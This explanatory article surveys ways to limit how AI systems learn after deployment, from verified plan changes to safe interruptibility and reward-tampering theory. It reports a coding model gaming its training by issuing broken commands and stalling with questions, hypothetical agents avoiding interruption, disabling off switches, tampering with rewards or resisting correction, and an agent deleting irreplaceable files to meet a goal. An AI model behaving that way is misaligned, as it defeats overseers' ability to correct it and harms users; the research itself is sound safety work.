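# Limiting how advanced AI systems learn after training: whether it can work, and the alternatives

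## How an AI system can go on learning after training

Continual learning is learning that makes lasting changes to an AI system while people are using it. Most developers train a system, test it, and release the version they tested. A system that goes on learning can drift from that version, and its behaviour may change too. Since the 1990s, researchers have looked for ways to keep such learning within safe limits. Some proposals restrict the learning rule, the procedure that turns experience into a change in the system, or cap how far a change may go. The main alternatives leave the learning rule unchanged and either shape the system's behaviour through what training rewards or put people in charge of each change. How well these approaches can work depends on what changes when a system learns and where the change ends up.

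### Weights and gradient steps

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks: very long calculations that take in text as numbers and give a probability for each possible next piece of text. The numbers inside the network that training adjusts are its weights, or parameters. A large model has many billions of them, and together they determine what it does. No programmer picks their values. Training starts from more or less arbitrary ones and improves them step by step, usually with some version of gradient descent:

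θ' = θ − η∇L

θ is the full list of weights, and θ' is the list after one step. L is the loss, a number for how badly the model does on some set of examples. The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The learning rate η scales the step, and the minus sign moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a score called a reward, usually updates the weights with the same kind of step, using a loss that falls as the reward rises.

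For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight w, currently 3, and a training example pairs the input 2 with the right answer 10. The model outputs 6. With squared error as the loss, L = (6 − 10)² = 16, and the gradient is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so raising w lowers the loss. At a learning rate of η = 0.05, the new weight is 3 + 0.8 = 3.8, the output rises to 7.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. At η = 0.3, the step would be in the right direction but too long. It would raise w to 7.8, past the ideal value of 5, giving an output of 15.6 and a loss of 31.36, almost double the starting value.

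Even a good step has a side effect. Suppose the model used to answer 3 to the input 1, correctly. After the step to 3.8, it answers 3.8, because both answers depend on the same weight. Real networks have far more weights, but they also share them between tasks, and training on new material can wipe out old abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else. New training can therefore overwrite refusals too.

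### The usual cycle, and what continual learning does to it

Developers normally separate learning from use. They train a model, freeze its weights, test the frozen model and deploy it. Later they collect feedback, train a successor, test it, and replace the old model with it. The model improves over the years, but it doesn't learn from users while serving them.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates continual learning with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. In the usual cycle, programmers use the same CodeBot, with its weights frozen, for months until version two is released. Under continual learning, small changes to the weights replace the version two release, and they happen whenever programmers accept, reject or correct CodeBot's suggestions. By month six, the weights differ from those of month one and from those the testers examined, so the test results gradually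 stop applying.

Writers disagree about what counts as continual learning. The Oxford group reserves the term for changes to the weights, so a chatbot that looks up a user's name in a stored file does not count. Subramani and Arike use a wider definition in the second essay of their 2026 series, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*. Their definition covers any agent that "undergoes persistent updates during deployment", wherever the update is stored. An agent here is a language model that takes actions with tools as well as answering. The wider definition is better for questions of safety, because a stored note can change what a system does next month just as a retrained weight can.

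Wider still is the scheme of Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), which has three levels:

- In-context learning: the system accumulates information over the turns of one session and loses it when the session ends. Any long chat is an example.
- Storage-based learning: the system writes to an external store and reads from it in later turns or sessions, while its weights stay fixed.
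- Parameter-based learning: experience after release changes the weights themselves, or even the network's architecture.

In-context learning alone has no lasting effect, so it falls just outside this section's definition of continual learning. But storage-based learning works through it. The system fetches a note and adds it to the text the model is reading, which changes how the model behaves. A single product can combine all three levels.

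### Where the change is stored

Subramani and Arike sort updates by the part of the agent that holds them: the weights; the context window, which is the text a model can take in at one time; the memory bank, a store outside the model; the scaffold, the ordinary program that calls the model and passes its output along; and the tools the agent can use.

| Place | What a change there looks like | Nearest level in Pacchiardi and colleagues |
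| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Further training produces a new checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) | Parameter-based |
| Context window | A record of earlier attempts stays in view during a long task | In-context |
| Memory bank | The agent saves a note about a user or a project | Storage-based |
| Scaffold | The program adds a planning step before each action | Storage-based |
| Tools | The agent writes a small program and keeps it for reuse | Storage-based |

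The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. A method called Cartridges, from Eyuboglu and colleagues (2025), compresses a document into a block of numbers that the model can load in place of the text. Subramani and Arike classify it as a memory bank, while Pacchiardi and colleagues list what appears to be the same work under weight modification. An operator can delete such a block as easily as a text file, but nobody can read it, so storing what a system learns outside its weights does not guarantee that people can see what it has learned.

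### What systems had in late 2026

Storage-based learning was by then an ordinary product feature. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began as a list of facts that the model saved mainly when a user asked it to. It has since become a background process that goes through past chats and writes up what it finds. The newest version began to reach paying users in the United States around June 2026. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) also uses the word "dreaming" for how Claude organises and corrects its memory. *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that since August, Claude's chats have shared one memory with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

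Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps its memory in files. Every session starts with an empty context window. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the session then loads instructions that users have written in files named CLAUDE.md and notes that Claude has written for itself about matters such as build commands and users' corrections. Claude takes these notes by default, and each session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them. Claude treats the instructions and notes as context and may fail to follow them, so a user who wants to be certain that an action is blocked has to block it in the surrounding software.

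The weights of deployed models, however, mostly stayed fixed. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told Kantrowitz (2026) in January that continual learning "has not been cracked yet", and in October Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed language models as "largely static". The clearest exception is Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a loop that gathers billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' work with the current version, turns the users' reactions into rewards, computes new weights, tests for regressions and deploys the result. Each round takes about five hours.

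Whether that is continual learning or a very fast version of the usual cycle is partly a matter of taste. Each user still talks to a frozen checkpoint, which Cursor has tested for at most five hours. Subramani and Arike cite Cursor as a system without automatic weight updates, but they also give Composer as an example of updating weights in deployment. Cursor's account supports the second description. Other firms can now buy similar loops. According to *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* (Dotson, 2026), Microsoft's Foundry platform lets business customers apply reinforcement learning to supported models with their own data, and each improvement becomes the baseline for the next.

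### Why developers want it and others want it limited

A model that stops learning after training becomes outdated. CodeBot, trained in January, has no information about a software library released in March, and it will repeat a mistake on a team's code no matter how often the team corrects it. Subramani and Arike argue that language-model agents collectively accumulate research experience much faster than any person but retain little of it, so a method that let them learn from all that work could greatly improve their abilities. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* argues that learning gradually is a large part of what makes human workers economically valuable.

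Cursor had a narrower reason for training on real sessions. Its engineers can simulate a computer quite faithfully but not the user, and real sessions remove the need to. Jackson and colleagues report modest gains for Composer 1.5. In a comparison on live traffic, users kept the model's edits in their code 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster.

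The case for limits begins with developers losing control over training material. Before release, they can choose what a model learns from and remove tasks that reward bad habits, but afterward the model learns from whatever work it is given. Subramani and Arike's *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* treats this as a new phase of training with its own objective, doing well at the assigned job, and compares it to how people whose employers reward billable hours can become less honest about how they spend their time.

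Composer has already learned ways to avoid penalties in training. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was never penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed both habits and corrected the training. Jackson and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, arguing that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark and that each attempt to cheat works like a bug report.

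That reassurance applies only to cheating that users dislike. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical case in which users would be pleased. Some users push back when CodeBot refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate reasons. A model that learns from user satisfaction will come to refuse everyone less often, even though no one has attacked it and no one complains. This would happen through the ordinary learning process, which adjusts the model's weights toward behavior that is rewarded.

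Another worry is that odd conclusions a model reaches about its own goals can persist. Without memory, these conclusions disappear when the chat ends, but Subramani and Arike note that an agent with lasting memory can keep them, and that agents sharing a memory bank can pass them on. Chan observes in a 2025 keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single static model, so they were not built for this problem.

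### What a limit could act on

The formula θ' = θ − η∇L is useful for laying out the options. A developer could restrict the learning rule itself, for instance by replacing plain gradient descent with a procedure that provably preserves some property at every step. Or the developer could keep the rule and limit the change it produces, η∇L. This limit could cap the size of the change or forbid changes in directions that would damage a chosen behaviour.

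Restrictions on data act inside L by limiting the examples that go into it, but they can backfire. When Cursor filtered invalid commands out of its training data, the model learned to produce them as a result. Subramani and Arike also point out that a company offering fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a customer's data) can screen the whole dataset before it starts, whereas an attacker could feed a continually learning agent one harmless-looking item at a time.

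Finally, a restriction can apply to where the system stores what it learns, the θ in the formula. The strictest version freezes all the weights and lets the system learn only through notes and files. A milder version, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists among its possible responses, would divide the network into stable parts that hold the safety behaviour and plastic parts that learn. Current models are not divided this way. Text is also unlikely to replace weights altogether. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a companion essay in Subramani and Arike's series, predicts that some memories will be more efficient as text and others as weights.

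Choosing L, what training rewards, is another way to steer learning, but it doesn't limit how much the system learns.

### Bounded and legible updates

How much a restriction achieves depends on two properties. The first is whether updates are bounded, meaning that they cannot move the system more than a set distance from the tested version. Limiting the size of each step does not limit the total change. In the one-weight model, a rule that no step may exceed 0.5 still allows forty steps in the same direction to move w from 3 to 23, whereas a rule that w must stay between 2 and 4 holds after any number of steps. Similarly, comparing each Composer checkpoint with the one before would not by itself show how far the model had moved in a month. With billions of weights, it is also unclear how to define distance, because a numerically small change can have a large effect on behaviour.

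An update is legible if people can read and check it, as they can with the note "run the tests before committing". A change to a billion weights is not legible, at least with current methods, even though the engineer who made it can print out every number.

A change can be readable without being well bounded, or the reverse. A one-line note that a user has permission for all security work is easy to read but could greatly change an agent's behavior, while a tiny adjustment to the weights may be well bounded, yet a reviewer may learn nothing from it. Both properties also come in degrees. ChatGPT's users can read and correct a summary of what the system has gathered about them, but the summary doesn't include everything stored. OpenAI tells users who want to remove one remembered fact to delete the saved memory, the chat in which they first mentioned it, and the fact itself anywhere else it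 appears, including files and connected apps.

If an agent's updates are readable, a filter can inspect what the agent has kept rather than only what it has seen, and an operator can remove memories once the agent's behaviour has drifted too far. Subramani and Arike think every risk they discuss is much more severe when updates are both unbounded and unreadable, and they hope companies will not publicly release agents with unbounded updates.

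## Early proposals: learning steps proved not to break a rule

Software agents that could carry out tasks on a computer by themselves were new in the early 1990s. Weld and Etzioni, in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), predicted that society would reject them unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent deletes irreplaceable files to do it, without backing them up. Weld and Etzioni called for ways to prevent such harm that a computer can apply in a reasonable time.

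Their own attempt used a constraint called "dont-disturb", which forbids the agent from making a condition false if it was true when the agent started work. In the disk example, the condition is that every file is either still on the disk or on a backup tape. Before the agent adds an action to its plan, it checks the action's effects against each constraint. Deleting a file with no backup would break this one, so the agent must back the file up first or free the space some other way. If it can do neither, it must refuse the order. A weaker constraint, "restore", makes the agent clean up after itself, for instance by recompressing files after reading them, but a direct order overrides it.

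The check takes little computation but relies on strong assumptions. The agent, which doesn't learn, must start with complete and correct information about its world, nothing else may change that world, and every action must have a predictable effect.

In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), Diana Gordon, a computer scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, developed the idea, from a 1998 conference paper, that some changes to an agent's plan provably cannot break a rule the plan obeyed before. The agent can make these changes without a new test.

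### Verify, learn, verify again

Gordon's agents follow plans in the form of finite-state automata, which are states with transitions between them, similar to a flow chart. Each state has a set of allowed actions, and conditions on the transitions determine the next state. Because the agent acts indefinitely, a plan S permits a set of endless action sequences, written L(S).

A property is a rule about those sequences, and a plan satisfies it only if every sequence in L(S) does. Gordon focuses on two kinds of property. An invariance property forbids something, such as deleting a user's file, at all times. A response property requires that whenever one event (the trigger) occurs, another (the response) eventually follows.

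Model checking automatically tests whether a plan satisfies a property by searching every state the plan can reach. For an invariance property, the checker looks for the forbidden action. For a response property, it looks for a loop in which the agent could stay forever after the trigger without giving the response. It either confirms the property or produces a counterexample, which is a sequence that the plan permits but that breaks the rule. Gordon mentions a model checker that found an error in a system for making buildings more resistant to earthquakes, where the error would have made the shaking worse.

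The full cycle runs as follows:

1. An engineer writes the first plan, or an evolutionary algorithm produces one in simulation by varying plans at random and keeping the best.
2. A model checker tests the plan, and the designers repair it if it breaks a property.
3. The agent starts work. When circumstances change, a learning operator alters the plan, for example by deleting a transition.
4. The model checker tests the altered plan, unless a theorem already guarantees the result.
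5. If the plan fails, the agent goes back to the old one and tries a different operator, or repairs the new plan with the counterexample as a guide.

Gordon leaves methods of repair to future work, so in practice a failed test means going back and trying something else.

### Two rovers and a lander

Gordon's running example is a mission to another planet. A far rover collects samples and hands them to an intermediate rover, which takes them to a lander, and the lander transmits data to Earth. The far rover's plan has two states, collecting and delivering. The intermediate rover's has receiving and delivering, and the lander's has transmitting, pausing and receiving. The mission has one property of each kind:

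- Invariance: the intermediate rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting.
- Response: if the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives.

Both rules concern more than one machine, so Gordon combines the three plans into a joint plan. Its 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states are combinations such as "collecting, receiving, transmitting". Even at this size, Gordon doubts that most readers could tell by looking whether the joint plan obeys the rules. The model checker confirmed that it obeys both. Each additional agent multiplies the number of joint states, so checking takes more work.

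Now suppose that the lander's transmitter is damaged, and the lander deletes "transmit" from its allowed actions. It can do this without any re-check.

### Why removing is safe and adding is not

Deleting an action from a plan S cannot add to L(S), the set of sequences the plan permits. If S' is the plan after learning, then L(S') ⊆ L(S). Every sequence in L(S) satisfied the property, so every sequence in L(S') does too. The argument works for plans of any size and for any property of this form, and it also covers deleting a transition or narrowing a transition's condition.

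Deletions also preserve response properties. This is less obvious, because a deletion may cut the route from the trigger to the response, but it also removes every sequence that used that route, and the remaining sequences were all acceptable before. However, a plan that permits no sequences at all satisfies every property, and the lander without "transmit" obeys both rules but sends nothing to Earth. The agent therefore needs a separate check that learning has not left it with a useless plan.

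Adding a transition, or widening the condition on one, can create sequences that nobody has checked. Moving a condition from one transition to another preserves invariance properties if the new destination was already reachable, because the agent can take only actions it could have taken before. But it may be able to take those actions in a new order, or repeat one forever, which can break a response property.

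Gordon gives a small counterexample. The rule is that action *a* must eventually lead to action *d*. In the plan's second state, action *e* keeps the agent there, and *a* moves it to a third state, after which *d* always follows. A learning operator then deletes the transition to the third state and makes *a* also keep the agent in the second state. The agent can now repeat *a* forever without reaching *d*. If *a* were picking up a sample and *d* were delivering it, the rover could keep collecting samples and never deliver one.

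| Change to the plan | Invariance, one shared plan | Response, one shared plan | Either kind, when each agent changes its own plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete an action or transition, or narrow a condition | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Move a condition to an existing transition, or make the agent stay where it is | Safe | Re-check | Re-check |
| Move a condition to a new transition that leads elsewhere | Re-check | Re-check | Re-check |
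| Add an action or transition, or widen a condition | Re-check | Re-check | Re-check |

The last column differs from the others because a change that is harmless in one agent's plan can allow new combinations in the joint plan. Suppose that, at the same time, the far rover delivers, the intermediate rover receives and the lander transmits. Under the original plans, the intermediate rover then moves to its delivering state and the lander to its receiving state. If the lander has learned to stay in its transmitting state instead, it has gained no new action, but the intermediate rover can now deliver while the lander transmits, which the invariance property forbids.

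### Re-checking faster

An agent that can only remove options can adapt little to new circumstances, so most useful learning requires changes that must be rechecked. Gordon therefore wrote algorithms that recheck only what a given change could have affected.

The largest speedup came when an operator widened the condition on an existing transition in a plan with a response property. The algorithm accepts the change if none of the new actions is a trigger and, when all the old actions on that transition were responses, all the new ones are too. It doesn't search the plan. On average it took about six millionths of a second, while a full check took 2,871 seconds (48 minutes), making it almost half a billion times faster.

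Gordon measured this on a Sun workstation in 30 runs, six for each of five properties. Three agents had plans of 45 states each, giving 91,125 joint states, with 12 possible joint actions. The plans were random, except that Gordon built them to contain no triggers before learning. The agents shared one joint plan because the algorithm is not valid when each agent changes its own plan.

The comparison overstates the fast algorithm's advantage because the full check did more work. The full check looked for every violation and ran a further search for each, finding an average of 12,553 violations per run, whereas the fast algorithm only accepts or rejects the change. The fast algorithm never accepts a change that breaks the property, but it often rejects changes that would preserve it. Half of its verdicts at this size were false alarms, as were a third for plans of 25 states. Gordon answers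 that an agent could test a long series of alternatives in less time than one full check takes. That is reasonable as long as one of the alternatives is both acceptable and useful.

The gains were smaller when one of three agents made an arbitrary change to its own 45-state plan. The incremental methods were then more than 200 times faster than a full check when verifying invariance properties, and about eight times faster for response properties.

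### The 2002 symposium

In 2002 AAAI, an association of AI researchers, held a symposium on safe learning agents as part of its spring series in Palo Alto, California. The ten papers in *Safe Learning Agents* took quite different approaches to safety. Some contributors favoured agents that learn through logic, arguing that people can predict and analyse the results more easily than those of reinforcement learning.

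Another approach on the programme limited the learning algorithm's choices without changing the algorithm itself. Perkins and Barto described it in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2002). Engineers first design several controllers for a physical system, and the learning agent decides only which one to use at each moment. The engineers base their designs on a Lyapunov function, a quantity a little like energy that falls as the system approaches the condition they want. If every controller lowers this quantity, so does any pattern of switching between them. The guarantee therefore holds for almost any reinforcement learning algorithm, including one that nobody understands. However, the engineers have to know the physical system well enough to design safe controllers.

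Jensen and Lesser, in *Social Pathologies of Adaptive Agents*, described systems in which agents improve their own performance without improving the performance of the whole. Gordon's lander is a similar case, but it involves a safety rule rather than performance. Shapiro and Schachter, in *User-agent value alignment* (2002), worked on incentives instead. They considered a user and a machine that have different values and perceive a problem in different terms. They identified conditions that trust between them requires and proved that it is always possible to create those conditions.

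### Proofs that change along with the model

Gordon's rovers act in separate steps, and their designers know every possible transition. A car moves continuously, and its designers may be unsure how hard its brakes grip or what the obstacle ahead will do. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) extended the idea of proving that a change won't break a rule to such systems.

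In their work a model consists of equations for how the physical system moves and a program that controls it. The safety claim has this form:

initial condition → [(control; motion)*] safe

It means that if the system starts in the initial condition, it will stay safe no matter how many times the controller acts and the system then moves. In their simplest example, a car starts with a velocity of zero or more, its controller can only accelerate or coast, and the claim is that its velocity never becomes negative. A theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks formal proofs, establishes such claims.

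A verification-preserving model update takes a model and its proof and returns a new model with a new proof. One such update adds a noise term to the equations to allow for imperfect sensors, widens the controller's safety margins to match, and adjusts the proof. Another replaces a stationary obstacle with one that moves in a circle and makes the controller keep clear of the whole circle. Engineers make these updates mainly at the design stage, because recomputing models and proofs takes time. In proposals for agents that rewrite their own code, the agent finds the proof itself.

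The updates give the engineers a set of possible models. Once the system is running, the learning agent may take only actions that are safe under every model still in the set. It discards models that its observations contradict, so it can choose from more actions as it learns. One version of the method deliberately picks safe actions that will rule out models. Fulton and Platzer prove that the system never becomes unsafe if one of the starting models is accurate. Observations never contradict an accurate model, so the agent never discards it and takes only actions that are safe under it.

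They tested the method on a simulation of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic in front. An unknown factor distorted the car's acceleration and could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no safety violations, and it had 204 fewer crashes and earned more reward than one of their earlier methods. However, the theorem applies only if the starting set includes a model that matches the real car, whereas Weld and Etzioni required complete information about the world.

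### What a large neural network offers

Gordon's guarantee depends on a small explicit plan, a formal property and a short list of operators with known effects. A large language model only partly meets these conditions.

A language model has no explicit plan. Its closest equivalent to states is the set of texts it might be reading, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^120 different texts of just 24 tokens. Gordon mentions a system of 10^120 states as one of the largest that anyone had model-checked by 2000, using special techniques that reduce the search but work only for some systems. A more basic problem is that a language model gives some probability to every possible next token, so it permits every sequence unless a filter intervenes. Without a filter, L(S) already contains every violation, so proving that L(S') ⊆ L(S) doesn't rule any out. A useful rule would have to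 limit how likely a violation is, and Gordon's method does not cover plans that involve chance.

A program can check an agent's commands against a formal rule such as "never delete a file that has no backup", but not against "never deceive the user", because nobody has defined deception precisely enough to test. Weld and Etzioni had the same trouble with harm, and they did not claim that their constraints were the right way to formalise it.

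As an operator, gradient descent is a short enough rule, but an ordinary gradient step has no equivalent of simply deleting an action. In the one-weight model, the step from 3 to 3.8 replaced the answer to every input except zero. In Gordon's terms, each replacement is a deletion combined with an addition, which always needs a re-check. Work on certified regions is an attempt to avoid these re-checks by proving a property in advance for a whole set of weight values, so that a step within the set needs no new proof.

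The older results apply more directly to the software around a network than to the network itself. Taking a tool away from an agent is a deletion in Gordon's sense, and the restriction holds however the agent's weights later change. Anthropic's advice to Claude Code users on blocking actions relies on the same point. The methods of Perkins and Barto and of Fulton and Platzer could also be applied around a neural network, because they restrict the actions available to the learner, whatever its internal design.

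Restrictions of this kind work best for rules about what an agent must never do, because taking away tools cannot make an agent do something, such as report its own mistakes. Even a simple prohibition is hard to enforce on an agent with general-purpose tools. An agent that has lost its delete command may still be able to overwrite a file with an empty one, so the people who write the rule have to think of every command with the same effect.

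## Early proposals: learning rules for agents that can be interrupted or can rewrite themselves

If nobody can list every harmful command in advance, someone has to be able to stop an agent when it does something unforeseen. But an agent that learns from experience may also learn from being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. On half of its trips outside it rains, and a worker has to switch the robot off and carry it in, so it gets no reward for those trips. This gives the robot an unintended reason to stay indoors. A more capable robot might learn to disable its off switch.

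### Interruptions that leave no trace in what the agent learns

In Orseau and Armstrong's solution, when the operator presses the button, an override makes the agent temporarily follow a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that the designers picked, such as stepping back from a cliff edge. The override doesn't directly change the agent's rewards or observations. In the record the agent learns from, it looks as if the agent chose these actions itself.

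The definition of safe interruptibility allows the override to fail sometimes. At step t it works with probability p_t, which must rise towards 1. The designers choose when to interrupt the agent and what it must then do. A policy is safely interruptible if, for every such choice, there is some schedule for p_t under which the agent's own policy, though learned from an interrupted history, eventually becomes as good as the best policy for a world with no more interruptions. The agent then acts as if nobody will interrupt it again.

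Whether an agent achieves this depends on its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard rules for reinforcement learning. Both keep a table Q(s, a), which holds an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, both move the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α × target

Here α is the learning rate. The two rules differ only in the target:

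- Q-learning: target = r + γ max Q(s', a'), taking the maximum over all actions a' available in the next state
- Sarsa: target = r + γ Q(s', a'), where a' is the action that the agent actually takes next

The reward just received is r, the next state is s', and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the reward r is 0 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. In the next state, the agent's own choice is worth 10, but the operator can force it to take an action worth 2. Q-learning uses the best action, so its target is 0.9 × 10 = 9 with or without the interruption. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, so its target is 9 without the interruption and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 with it. If the operator interrupts half the time, Sarsa's estimate settles around 5.4, the average of the two. Another route worth 6 then looks better, and the agent starts to avoid the place where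 people interrupt it. Under Q-learning, the first route keeps its value of 9.

Sarsa correctly estimates the value of what the agent actually does, interruptions included, which is why researchers call it an on-policy method. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows another one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa's accurate estimate can make an agent persistently avoid states where it may be interrupted. In their example, an agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying where it is, or 1 per step by moving to a second state, where the operator may force it to take an action that earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, moving is worth 2 without interruptions and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so the agent never moves.

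Their fix, Safe-Sarsa, samples a' from the agent's own policy even when the override has forced a different action. In the numerical example, this brings the target back to 9.

### What the interruption result assumes

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, bounded rewards, and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state forever, so the override can't be fully reliable from the start. If it always stopped the agent at a certain door, the agent would never learn what was behind it. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow is p_t = 1 − 1/log t. With natural logarithms, an agent on its millionth step would still ignore about 7% of interruptions, which is awkward for an emergency stop. Replacing the 1 in the numerator with a smaller constant reduces that share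 but also slows exploration. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, so the agent may be biased for some time before then.

How the interruption works also matters. If the button moved the robot into a switched-off state where the best action was worth only 2, both rules would have a target of 1.8, and Q-learning would also learn to avoid the button. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, therefore says that Q-learning's safety depends on the interruption overriding the agent's action instead of holding the agent in place.

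Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the operator has given the agent a correct reward function. They leave out scheduled interruptions, such as an hour's shutdown every night at 2 a.m., that a good agent should prepare for. They could not say whether every learning algorithm can be made safely interruptible. The doubtful cases include policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and are commonly used to train language models. *AI Safety Gridworlds* says that both these methods and Sarsa are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple modification sometimes helps.

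Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent, but the proof shows that a highly intelligent agent need not resist interruption. This weakens the argument that any sufficiently intelligent agent will resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward.

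### Judging plans by the present reward function

An agent could also interfere with the reward function itself. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) imagine a chess-playing agent that submits its moves as text. A bug also lets it submit a command that changes its scoring function to give everything the maximum score of 1.

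Whether the agent uses the command depends on which function it applies to its plans. If R_t is the reward function in force at time t and s_t is the state of the world at that time, there are two ways to score a plan:

- By future functions: add up R_t(s_t) over all future times
- By the present function: add up R_now(s_t) over all future times

Suppose the agent expects to win six of its next ten games if it plays on, and one if it uses the command and stops trying. If it scores these options with its future functions, using the command earns 10 and playing on earns 6, so it uses the command. If it uses its present function instead, the command earns only 1, so it plays on.

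Everitt and colleagues prove that if an agent judges outcomes by its current utility function and correctly predicts how each change to itself would affect its later behaviour, it makes only changes that do not lower expected utility, as measured by that function. If the agent instead assumes that it will always choose actions as it does now, it is indifferent between altering itself and leaving itself alone, so it may damage itself by accident.

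The same theorem implies that the agent will resist correction when its present function is wrong. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its user wants diamonds in the goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the error. The agent can also step on two tiles that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds.

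| Agent | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Scores plans by future functions | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present function and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function and plans as if it will never change | Neither avoids the user nor tampers, and collects diamonds |

Most people would want the last agent here, whose indifference resembles Q-learning's indifference to interruptions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that off-policy methods such as Q-learning may naturally behave like this agent, while some versions of Sarsa may behave like the one that avoids the user. But an indifferent agent also won't protect its reward function from accidents. The choice depends on whether the designers worry more about accidents or about being unable to correct the agent.

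These results depend, among other things, on the assumption that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This assumption can fail. If other parties can inspect the function before deciding whether to cooperate, the agent may gain by changing it. An agent that uses its present function can also still falsify the function's inputs. The chess agent could leave its scoring function alone and reprogram the board to display a win. An agent that protects its present function may also turn off its own learning if learning would change its goals, or stop exploring because exploration reduces reward in the short run.

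Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat the right reward function as unknown and the user's corrections as evidence about it. In the grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible. However, it may ignore a correction that it wrongly judges uninformative, and it could interrogate the user by force to get information.

All of this applies most directly to an agent that uses a reward function while it plans. A language model in use usually doesn't have one, because its reward function is part of the developer's training program. A developer who wants the model to judge plans by a fixed standard has to train it to do so, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the training will work.

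### The Gödel machine

Everitt and colleagues trace the use of the present reward function to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that can rewrite all of its own code. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named it after Kurt Gödel, a logician who studied mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher has axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function that accounts for expected future reward and the computation required.

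The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs. It carries out a rewrite only after proving this:

utility of switching now > utility of continuing with the present code

The present code would keep searching, so the right-hand side already includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. A rewrite that passes is therefore better than waiting for any alternative, as long as the axioms are consistent. Schmidhuber calls this global optimality. The rewrite may replace the proof searcher too. Gordon's verified learning steps had to preserve a particular rule, whereas here each change has to improve everything the machine values.

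Some of these proofs could be easy. If a rewrite would make one of the searcher's subroutines twice as fast and take very little time to carry out, the machine can prove that switching is better without calculating either utility exactly. But Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so the machine must pass up some real improvements. With limited time and memory, it must pass up many more. Its guarantee also depends on the axioms its designers give it. If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, or leave something people care about out of the utility function, the machine can adopt a harmful rewrite even though its proof is valid.

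### Why an agent has trouble trusting its successor

A related difficulty arises when an agent has to approve a successor that will make its own proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) call this the Löbian obstacle. They encountered it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, while studying agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

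Suppose agent A is deciding whether to build agent B, which could be A's next version. Both use the same axioms and rules of proof, called T. B takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe.

1. A can inspect B's code and prove that B will act only on proofs of safety.
2. A can't check B's future actions one by one. If it could, B would hardly be more capable than A.
3. A therefore needs a general principle: if T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
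4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that T already proves.
5. A can therefore establish the principle only for actions it has already proved safe, so it would have to check B's actions one by one after all.

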